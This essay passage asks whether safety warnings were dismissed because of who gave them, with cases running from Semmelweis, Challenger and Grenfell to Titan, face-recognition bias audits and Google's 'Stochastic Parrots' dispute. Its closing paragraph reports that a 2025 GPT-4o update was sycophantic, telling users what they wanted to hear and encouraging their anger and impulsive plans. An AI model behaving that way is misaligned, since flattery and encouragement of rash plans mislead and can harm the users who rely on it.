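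Doctors rejected Semmelweis's warning mostly for reasons other than who he was. The first published results were weak, and the theory contradicted what doctors believed and implied that they were killing their patients. But he did lose his post because of his low rank, and with it the chance to continue the trial. In 1854, under a successor who opposed his theory, 9.1 per cent of the mothers in the First Clinic died.

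### Alice Stewart and X-rays in pregnancy

Klein knew little about statistics, but the scientists who doubted Alice Stewart a century later included Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two founders of modern epidemiology. Stewart was a physician who ran a small research unit at Oxford. In the 1950s doctors regularly X-rayed pregnant women to see how the baby was lying, and most people assumed low doses of radiation were harmless. Stewart found that children who had been X-rayed in the womb were more likely to die of cancer.

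Stewart used a case-control design, in which researchers compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. This suits a rare disease, because following healthy children until a few fell ill would require far more children. Her team took 500 children who had died of leukaemia and 500 who had died of other cancers, matched each with a living child from the same area's birth register, and had interviewers question all the mothers about their pregnancies. The Royal College of Physicians (2018) recounts that she visited all 203 local health departments in England to get their help, and spent most of her £1,000 grant on train fares. In the first 35 pairs, mothers of dead children reported an X-ray three times as often as mothers of living ones. She published preliminary findings in 1956 and the full study in 1958.

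Critics objected to her reliance on the mothers' memories. A woman whose child has died may go over her pregnancy again and again, looking for a reason, while a woman with a healthy child may have forgotten most of hers. This difference is called recall bias, and it can create an apparent link where none exists. Suppose doctors had X-rayed one mother in ten in each group. If all the X-rayed mothers in the bereaved group remembered it and only half of those in the other group did, the bereaved mothers would report X-rays twice as often even if X-rays did no harm.

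The Medical Research Council (MRC), the government's medical research funder, commissioned Doll, Hill and Michael Court-Brown to check the finding. They studied 39,000 children whose mothers were known to have had X-rays, so the study didn't rely on anyone's memory, and they found no link with leukaemia. But the study included far fewer cases of leukaemia than Stewart's, so it was a weaker refutation than it seemed. If ten of the children would have died of leukaemia anyway, a 40 per cent increase in risk would add only four deaths, and a count of ten can easily vary by three or four by chance.

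In 1962 the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon avoided both difficulties. He studied 734,243 children born in 37 maternity hospitals in the north-eastern United States, checking the hospital records of all those who had developed cancer and of one in a hundred of the rest. The records were made before anyone knew which children would fall ill. Cancer deaths were about 40 per cent higher among the children whose mothers had been X-rayed. Stewart was right about the danger, although the increase was much smaller than her first 35 pairs had suggested.

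The recall objection had nothing to do with who Stewart was. Doll and Hill had faced similar doubts about their own interviews with lung-cancer patients in 1950, and had responded by following thousands of doctors to see which fell ill. The MRC also paid for a large study of her claim, which is the right response to a warning that may be true but rests on doubtful evidence. Its mistake was to put too much trust in a null result from so few cases.

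The hostility to Stewart herself is easier to see in her career. When she was a student at Cambridge in the 1920s, the men stamped in time with her steps as she walked into her first physiology lecture. When she took over social medicine at Oxford in 1950, the university downgraded the department to a unit and made her a reader, although her predecessor had been a professor. The MRC's leukaemia committee refused to fund her survey, though it may simply have doubted an untried plan. Her Oxford unit never received another MRC grant after 1962, which is harder to excuse because MacMahon had by then removed the main objection to her work.

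Even that may have a scientific explanation. In a 1996 television documentary, Doll described Stewart as "a bit slap-dash" and said she tended to accept results without checking them. His own study had failed to find the effect she found, so he was hardly a disinterested judge, but he was criticising the way she worked. Stewart also became a champion of the anti-nuclear movement, which would have made some colleagues wary of her later research on nuclear workers.

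Up to 1962, doctors doubted Stewart mostly because the evidence was uncertain. The evidence that they discounted her personally after that is mixed. X-rays of unborn children did not become rare until the 1980s, but hospitals had reasons unrelated to her for changing slowly. Obstetricians found the X-rays useful, and ultrasound, the alternative, took time to spread.

### The nurses in Winnipeg

Stewart was a fellow of the Royal College of Physicians and could publish in the *British Medical Journal*. The nurses who worked with Jonah Odim in Winnipeg, Canada, had no such platform. The city's Health Sciences Centre had hired Odim, an American surgeon in his first staff job, to restart its children's heart surgery programme. Twelve of his patients died between March and December 1994.

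The death rates people usually quote, 29 per cent for Odim's team and 11 per cent at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, are for high-risk operations, as Sibbald reported in *Twelve deaths in Winnipeg* (1998). Odim's team operated on 78 children, and 15 per cent of them died. Of the 34 who were high-risk patients, about ten died. At Toronto's rate, about four would have. The gap is hard to attribute to luck, but nobody could have calculated it in the spring, when the team had done only a few operations.

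The nurses could watch the surgeon at work, so they didn't need to wait for the totals. Carol Youngson, a charge nurse in the operating theatre, recalled thinking on her first day with Odim that "this guy has never done this before". She was nearly right, as he had very little experience operating on his own. John Mayer, a senior surgeon who had worked with him in Boston, told the inquest he had been uneasy about doing anything beyond fairly simple cases with Odim. Nobody from Winnipeg had phoned Mayer before hiring Odim.

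Associate Chief Judge Murray Sinclair heard 86 witnesses over nearly three years. According to a 2001 report in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, he found that poor management, mistakes in surgery or mishaps had played a part in five of the deaths, all of which might have been prevented. In his view, three more children might have lived if the hospital had sent them to a larger centre, and he could find an acceptable explanation for only one death. He also found that the nurses had raised legitimate concerns and that the hospital had not taken them seriously.

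It is harder to say who should have listened. The nurses kept raising their worries within the programme throughout 1994, but the hospital had no complaints procedure. Youngson said afterwards that nobody seemed to know who Odim reported to, and the hospital's president and several vice-presidents denied knowing of any problem. So the warnings failed partly because nobody was responsible for receiving them, and a warning from someone more senior might have failed for the same reason.

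Sinclair wrote in his report that the hospital had not always treated nurses' warnings with the same respect or seriousness as doctors'. Christine Ceci went further in *Gender, power, nursing* (2004), arguing that common ideas about nurses as women limited what they could do about their concerns. Her interpretation of the inquest would be hard to test because almost every nurse involved was a woman, which makes the effect of sex difficult to separate from that of rank.

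The anaesthetists ranked higher than the nurses but worked in the same theatre, saw the same operations and gave nearly the same warning in the same year. When they grew reluctant to take part in Odim's procedures, the hospital temporarily slowed the programme down. The nurses' complaints had no comparable effect.

The anaesthetists had another advantage besides being doctors. Surgeons can't operate without them, so their reluctance stopped work whether or not anyone believed them, much as the Grand Prix drivers' boycotts had done. But the programme resumed after this slowdown, and children went on dying until 21 December, when the head of paediatrics, Brian Postl, closed it on the day of the twelfth death.

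Odim said he was a scapegoat for the hospital's own troubles, and he had a point. The hospital had suspended the same programme in 1983 for nearly identical reasons, and his predecessor had resigned in 1993, complaining of a lack of support. Manitoba had 1.1 million people, while the average Canadian children's heart unit served 2.6 million. A CMAJ editorial concluded that there had been errors at every level, including the decision to run such a programme with so few patients. These problems help explain why the children died, but not why the hospital took doctors' warnings more seriously than nurses'.

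The evidence that warnings were given less weight because of who delivered them is strong in Winnipeg, and stronger than for Semmelweis or Stewart. It concerns rank, since the relevant comparison is between a nurse and an anaesthetist. The size of the effect is less clear, because even the doctors' warning protected the children only for a while.

### A consultant at Bristol

Stephen Bolsin had the rank that the Winnipeg nurses lacked. He became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England in 1988 and soon came to think that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, who was also a doctor. Later he and a colleague, Andrew Black, gathered figures on the unit's results. The operations continued until January 1995, when a small boy, Joshua Loveday, died during an operation that Bolsin had opposed.

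A public inquiry later estimated that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. The inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* sets out who raised concerns, to whom and how. Bolsin was the best known of the people who raised them.

Bolsin's case shows that a doctor's rank did not guarantee a hearing. In Winnipeg the anaesthetists withheld their services together and got a response within the year, while Bolsin wrote letters and collected data for more than four years. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons whose results worried Bolsin, became the hospital trust's medical director, so a complaint about the surgery could end up with him. Critics objected that Bolsin had shown his figures to colleagues without taking them to the surgeons. Hospitals at the time also had no agreed standard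 for how many deaths were too many.

The evidence that Bristol's managers discounted Bolsin personally is mixed. Some colleagues treated him as a troublemaker, and he left for Australia. But Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, also tried to stop the operation on Joshua Loveday. Angelini had more standing on the subject than any anaesthetist, and the operation still went ahead.

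## Did the messenger matter before Challenger, Columbia, Grenfell and Titan?

At Bristol, a professor's standing was not enough to stop one operation. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, came closer to stopping a launch. On the evening of 27 January 1986, their company formally advised NASA not to fly Challenger the next morning because of the cold, but by about eleven that night it had reversed its advice. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

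In the popular account of Challenger, engineers gave a clear warning and managers overruled them. The account draws on testimony described in *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Engineers testified that they had worried about the boosters' rubber seals for years, and that executives and Marshall managers rejected their calls for a delay. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the managers weren't persuaded, or why many of the same engineers had agreed to earlier flights with damaged seals.

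### Challenger's seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in every joint. At ignition, the pressure inside bent the joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the widening gaps within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it had to seal the joint.

Cold makes rubber stiff and slow. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes bench tests that Thiokol ran in 1985. At 100°F, an O-ring stayed in contact with metal that was moving away from it. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

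Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. Inspectors had just found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight, and that gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would cost lives. He asked for a team devoted to the problem.

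Lund announced a team within three weeks, so the memo did have an effect. But the team got little help. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Boisjoly's memo was about erosion and did not mention cold. Cold became the urgent question only on 27 January, when forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had found jet-black soot between the rings from that flight.

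### The teleconference

That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their charts by telephone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended not launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, challenged the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

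Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also let soot past a primary ring. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. He later told the Rogers Commission that NASA staff had asked him to quantify his concern, and that he had said he couldn't and knew only that cold was "away from goodness".

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers, and the company recommended launch. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

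Lund explained afterwards that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he could not. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, data that could have justified a delay could now justify a launch.

The data were also stronger evidence than the charts made them look. The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals, which included flights at both 53°F and 75°F. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches with seals at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Neither side made that comparison, although both could have done so from existing records.

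### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the disaster's tenth anniversary, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers and engineers had come to accept a dangerous joint by following their own procedures. She rejected the popular account that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* introduces her book.

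She called this the normalisation of deviance. A working group finds that something is not performing as designed, studies it and judges the risk acceptable. The group then treats that level of damage as normal, and compares the next, slightly worse finding with it instead of with the original design. (Barry Turner, on whom Vaughan drew, had already argued that disasters develop over years of misread signs.)

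The seals fit this description well. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Engineers worked out how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and the shuttle kept flying. By early 1985 Thiokol described gas getting past a primary ring as "not desirable but is acceptable". The April 1985 flight produced erosion of 0.171 inches, although the engineers' model allowed at most 0.090. They decided that a leak test had missed a ring that could not seal, and they relied on a higher test pressure for later flights. The higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, and those holes let gas reach the rings.

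Boisjoly had gone along with much of this. He told the commission that the bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The engineers who objected on 27 January were therefore asking their managers to reject overnight a way of reasoning they had all used for years.

Vaughan's other term, structural secrecy, means that an organisation's separate units, levels and specialised reports can keep people from understanding what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Mulloy had put a formal launch constraint on the shuttle in July 1985 because of the seals, and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for launches did not know the constraint existed. At about 11.30 on the night of the teleconference, Mulloy rang one of them, Arnold Aldrich, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention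 the argument over the O-rings, because he thought his own level had settled it. The launch director later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

On Vaughan's account, the engineers lost the argument the night before the launch because they could not meet a standard that both sides accepted. At both Thiokol and Marshall, an argument needed numbers, and an experienced engineer's unease was not enough. The engineers' 53°F limit was only the coldest temperature anyone had tried. Boisjoly did not dispute the managers' right to decide, and testified that he'd had his say.

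Vaughan's explanation works better for the years before the launch than for the evening before it. NASA's own rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to higher levels, so the waivers were habitual but also broke a rule. The demand for numbers also applied mostly to one side. Mulloy relied on two tests at 30°F to show that a ring would work in the cold, but they used a laboratory device instead of a real joint. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, which is closer to the popular version than Vaughan's explanation is.

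### Did Thiokol's engineers have too little rank?

In 1978 and 1979, Marshall's own engineers objected to the joint in two memos. Leon Ray wrote them and his branch chief, John Miller, signed them, but the more senior signature did not help, and the commission could find no reply. At that time NASA's engineers were worried and Thiokol was defending the design, so the objection failed when it came from the customer, as it later did when it came from the contractor.

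Lund is the closer comparison. He was a vice-president, he presented the engineers' conclusion himself, and he was one of the four managers who reversed it. Boisjoly might have held out in Lund's job, but because of his convictions rather than his rank.

The engineers' warning was rejected mostly for reasons other than who gave it: the evidence was presented poorly, the customer applied pressure, and the reporting channel did not reach the people in charge of the launch. Rank did matter in one way, because Hardy would not overrule Thiokol's formal advice even though he thought it was wrong. This let the company block the launch, but its engineers could not block the company's decision.

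### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a block of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA (2011) puts the block at up to 27 inches long and its speed relative to the shuttle at more than 400 miles an hour. It struck near the carbon panels that protected the wing's front edge from the heat of re-entry. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the film did not show whether the wing was damaged. Military satellites and telescopes might have shown whether it was.

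Three people separately requested pictures, according to the accident board's account in Spaceflight Now. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a manager at Kennedy Space Center who had top-secret clearance and knew how to request military images. A manager at United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, asked Lambert Austin, who headed a shuttle engineering office in Houston. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the team assessing the debris strike, emailed a manager in his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" outside agencies for help.

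Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department directly about images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, heard of this on 22 January and asked senior colleagues who had a "requirement" for the images. None of them said they had one, and she did not ask the debris team. NASA withdrew the request that day. A NASA liaison officer then wrote to the military that the one problem the episode had revealed was the need to make such requests through official channels.

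Rocha's request failed because he sent it up the engineering chain of command rather than to the people running the mission. The board thought this made the request look like something engineers would find useful, not something the flight needed. Managers then wanted the team to show that the images were mandatory, but the team needed the images to find out how bad the damage was. This put the team in much the same position as Lund. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

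Ham asked who was making the request. The military was ready to help, and she would have found it much harder to refuse if a member of her own management team had claimed the requirement. That suggests the requests were discounted because of who made them. The requesters lacked standing within the mission's chain of command, but they weren't all low in rank. Hale was a senior manager, and his request failed too.

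Managers made people who wanted to look at the wing go through channels and prove a need, but did not ask the same of people who were reassuring. They took informal advice from Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who told them that the foam was not a danger. He had no official role on the debris team, and the carbon panels were not his speciality. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

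That difference may have come from the message and not the messenger. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as Thiokol had treated soot. Ham also doubted that the crew could do anything about serious damage. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the board, told Congress it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

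The evidence that the messenger mattered before Columbia's loss is mixed. The requests clearly failed partly because they came from outside the approved channel, but a manager who believed that foam was harmless might have found another reason to refuse a request made through that channel.

### The residents of Grenfell Tower

Unlike the engineers at NASA, who were trying to persuade their colleagues, the residents of Grenfell Tower were tenants and leaseholders complaining to a landlord. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in the tower, a block of social housing in west London, spread to its new cladding, climbed the outside of the building and killed 72 people.

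The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned Grenfell Tower, and a tenant management organisation (TMO) ran it. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the council paid for the refurbishment that added the cladding, but the TMO managed the work with a good deal of autonomy. The Independent quotes the inquiry's conclusion that relations between the TMO and residents from 2011 to 2017 were increasingly marked by "distrust, dislike, personal antagonism and anger".

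Inside Housing, reporting on the same findings, says the TMO regarded some residents as "militant troublemakers" influenced by a few activists, chiefly Edward Daffarn, whose style it found offensive. Daffarn had set up the Grenfell Action Group in 2010 and a blog in 2012, partly to raise concerns about fire safety. The inquiry described him as intelligent and articulate. It also said both sides had contributed to the mistrust.

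The group's best-known post, *KCTMO – Playing with fire!*, appeared in November 2016, seven months before the disaster. It predicted that only a catastrophe with serious loss of life would expose the landlord's incompetence. Residents had complained about blocked access for fire engines, out-of-date extinguishers, power surges that damaged appliances, and poor instructions on what to do in a fire. They had not identified the main danger, the cladding panels' plastic core, which burned fiercely. The group was right that the TMO was neglecting fire safety and right to fear a deadly fire, but its post did not give the landlord a reason to take the cladding down.

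Other people, none of them militant tenants, were in a better position to know about the cladding. In 2001 a government-commissioned test showed how violently panels with that kind of core could burn, and officials did not publish the result. In November 2014 Claire Williams, the TMO's project manager, had an earlier tower-block fire at Lakanal House in mind when she emailed the main contractor to ask about the cladding's fire resistance. She received no written answer.

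The TMO's executives also kept its board from seeing professional advice on other fire-safety failings, even though the consultants had standing and no history of quarrels with the TMO. In 2009 a consultancy, Salvus, found 19 breaches of fire-safety law, but a report to the board that year left them out, according to Building's *KCTMO responsible for 'systemic failings' in fire safety management, Grenfell Inquiry finds*. The inquiry blamed the chief executive, Robert Black, and his executive team.

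The evidence that source discount affected the handling of residents' fire safety complaints is mixed. The TMO's hostility towards Daffarn and his neighbours is well documented, and it concerned their social position and activism as well as their tone. But the TMO also withheld a consultant's findings from its own board, so it might have neglected the same complaints from a politer tenant. Source discount can't explain what happened with the cladding, because residents gave no warning about it. The landlord's contempt may still have done harm, since residents who expected to be insulted had less reason to ask what the cladding was made of.

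### The warnings about Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, charged people large sums to visit the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its submersible, Titan, had a hull made of carbon fibre, which is light but had little track record at such depths. On 18 June 2023 it imploded, killing all five people inside, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive.

*Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as an inadequate engineering process that never established how strong the hull was. It also criticises how OceanGate analysed readings from the hull's sensors. The layers of carbon fibre had begun to separate, and the company had kept diving.

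David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, had warned Rush more than five years earlier. Michigan Public (2025) reported his testimony that an accident was "inevitable". According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he inspected the first version of Titan and on 18 January 2018 handed in a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He did not want anyone to use the vessel in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them.

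At a two-hour meeting the next day, which Rush recorded, Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull and objected in particular to taking people down in it before it had been through rigorous pressure tests. Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his detailed approach to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the correct method was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". He also said he would not force people to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later, citing an impasse over the hull in the dismissal letter.

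Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower retaliation. OceanGate sued him. The OSHA investigator had a backlog and never began investigating, and his email about the case never reached the intended Coast Guard official. Lochridge, worn down by the legal fight, withdrew the complaint in December 2018. The government therefore missed a chance to intervene because its process failed, not because anyone there had considered Lochridge's warning and doubted him.

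People outside the company were worried too. In early 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established practices. A draft warned that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Many of them belonged to a professional body, the Marine Technology Society, which decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter, but a copy reached Rush anyway. He rang the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving, and the chairman replied that Rush had never paid to join.

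Rush also suspected his critics' motives. In 2018 he told Rob McCallum, who led deep-sea expeditions, that he was tired of industry players using safety arguments to stop innovation, according to emails BBC News published after the implosion. Established builders stood to lose if a cheap carbon-fibre submersible succeeded, so Rush had some grounds for suspicion. He could have addressed it by having an independent body test the hull.

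Rush also rejected similar warnings from people who had worked or dived with him, so he may not have ignored the industry just because its members were outsiders to his company. In April 2019 a submersible owner who had joined him on a dive to 3,760 metres heard noises like gunshots, and later wrote to him that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. Rush replied that he planned as many as five more dives to collect data. OceanGate's director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition. In May a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull, and the company cancelled the trip. Rush fired the director of engineering soon afterwards.

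The crack supported Lochridge's warning about the first hull. The hull that imploded was a second one, which he never inspected. It made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it began carrying paying passengers to the Titanic. His main objection, that OceanGate was putting people into a hull it had not properly tested, applied to the second hull too.

Rush believed the danger was manageable because sensors that detected the sound of breaking fibres would give the pilot enough warning to surface. An engineer from the University of Washington who had worked on the project testified that the system could help show whether the hull was still fit for use between dives. It was not designed to predict an imminent failure during a dive. Money was also a factor. OceanGate spent passengers' fees on running costs as they came in, and by 2023 it was asking staff to go without pay for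 a time.

The warnings about Titan were mostly rejected because of that theory, the cost of proper testing and Rush's determination to dive. He did treat critics as outsiders, but often this began after they had disagreed with him. Two insiders came to be seen this way largely because they gave warnings. Rush had hired Lochridge for his caution and then decided that Lochridge held the wrong beliefs. In 2022 an OceanGate director told a contractor who had raised concerns about navigation and a loud bang in the hull that she had "a bad attitude" and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early.

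The director of engineering was more successful than the others because OceanGate required his approval before an expedition could go ahead. Rush left that post vacant for the 2023 season. The US Coast Guard concluded that this meant no new director could block the dives.

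## Have warnings about AI been dismissed because of who gave them?

The argument over Titan ended when the hull failed. Some arguments over AI have ended too, usually because somebody ran a test, but others concern disasters that have not happened and may never. When we know the outcome, we can ask whether the warning was correct and whether people rejected it because of who gave it. In an open dispute, we can only ask whether critics are responding to the argument or to the person making it.

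### The face-recognition audits

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and had a dermatologist determine each person's skin type. They then tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on the portraits. The products got the sex wrong for between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

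According to O'Brien's *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019), the chief scientist of IBM Research answered Buolamwini's email almost at once. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto, error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

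This time they also tested Amazon's Rekognition, which the company sold to police forces. It misclassified 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, rejected the results in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that guessing someone's sex and matching photographs of faces were separate functions, and that the researchers had tested only the first. He also objected that they had used a version from before a large update in November and had not reported how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer. He said Amazon's own test, on 12,000 pictures of people from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference between the groups.

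The complaint about the old version is true but weak, since Amazon's customers were using that version in August too. Wood's point about confidence is better. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. The main difference was that IBM counted only answers given with at least 99 per cent confidence. But in the original test, the software's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold removes more of them from the count.

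Wood was also right that analysis and recognition are different. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people had widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. They then tested face recognition by running 18 million photographs through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They looked in particular at false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, an error that can lead police to the wrong person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, and they were higher for women than for men.

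The Security Industry Association (2020) said the same results confirmed that the technology worked far better across racial groups than people had heard. It had some grounds, because NIST could not detect a difference in false positives for some of the most accurate search algorithms. Amazon did not take part, so the results do not show how Rekognition would have performed. One Amazon customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, argued that bias in the software did no harm because a person made the final decision. NIST's report cited evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces, which casts some doubt on that argument.

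The warning was correct and gave Amazon good reason to look for bias in its face matching, even though the researchers had tested a related function rather than the one the police relied on.

Amazon could have held several things against Buolamwini. She was still a student, she had founded a campaign group called the Algorithmic Justice League, and she named the companies whose products failed. Wood did accuse the researchers of spreading false conclusions through the news media, but he argued mostly about their methods. (In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini in turn pointed to her critics' interests.)

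In April 2019 about two dozen AI researchers published a letter defending the study and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. VentureBeat reported that they included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. The researchers disputed Wood's claim that the two functions relied on completely different technology. The ACLU of Northern California called their voice "uniquely authoritative" in its *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police until June 2020, when it announced a pause during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

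Amazon rejected the warning mostly for reasons other than who gave it. It had a product to protect and a partly sound technical objection, and it did not change course when far more eminent people made the same case in a letter. IBM had responded quickly to the same graduate student, Buolamwini. Neither comparison is perfect. Gebru also signed the letter, and IBM may have moved faster because Buolamwini had named it alongside two of its competitors.

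### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. They warned that training these models used a great deal of energy, and that the models would absorb prejudices from internet text too large for anyone to check. They also warned that people would mistake fluent output for understanding, and that researchers would neglect better ideas while pursuing ever larger models.

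Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She offered to remove her own name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and agreed to a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was settled. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it ignored research showing that engineers had already partly solved some of the problems, Fortune (2020) reported. He also said that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Gebru and members of her team disputed his view of the paper, as did Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft. Bio-IT World's *Google Wades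 Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020) quotes him as finding it hard to see what could cause an uproar.

Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to an unusual standard. The paper's subject may have mattered more than who wrote it, because Le Roux was not writing about the dangers of a technology at the centre of Google's business.

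Dean had a stronger case about energy. The paper repeated another group's estimate that developing one language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues (2021), a group that included Dean, later calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the true figure was about 88 times smaller. But that calculation came out months after the dispute, so the earlier paper cannot be faulted for omitting it.

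Tone played a part in Gebru's departure. After Google rejected the paper, she emailed an internal list for women in its AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the message, in which she told colleagues that writing more documents would tire them out and "no one will listen". She suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside. Google reportedly told her that the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. But Google had already asked her to withdraw the paper, so the email cannot have been the reason for that request.

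Some people think that race and sex explain it better. MIT Technology Review (2020) noted that Gebru was one of very few Black women at Google Research, and an essay from the MIT Media Lab places her dismissal in a centuries-old pattern of disbelieving and discrediting Black women. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team and worked on the paper, is white. Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files. So being white did not protect Mitchell, but we don't know how Google would have answered Gebru's ultimatum if a white man had sent it.

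Google offered to let the paper go ahead without its employees' names, which suggests that the company was less worried about people reading the argument than about them seeing Google's name on it, which would have given the warning more weight.

The paper's warnings about data and misplaced trust have held up well. Language models still state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and their makers disclose little about the training text. The industry's energy use has grown enormously, as the paper warned, but the best-known energy figure was wrong. The concern that larger models would misdirect research has held up poorly, because language models now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

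The evidence that Google discounted the warning because of Gebru is mixed. The company applied a standard that at least one colleague had never faced, and it treated her manner as a reason to end her employment immediately. But its commercial interest in language models explains why it rejected the paper about as well. NDTV reported that Google ended its internal investigation in February 2021 with a plan to clarify how it approves papers.

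### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as complimenting them, it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

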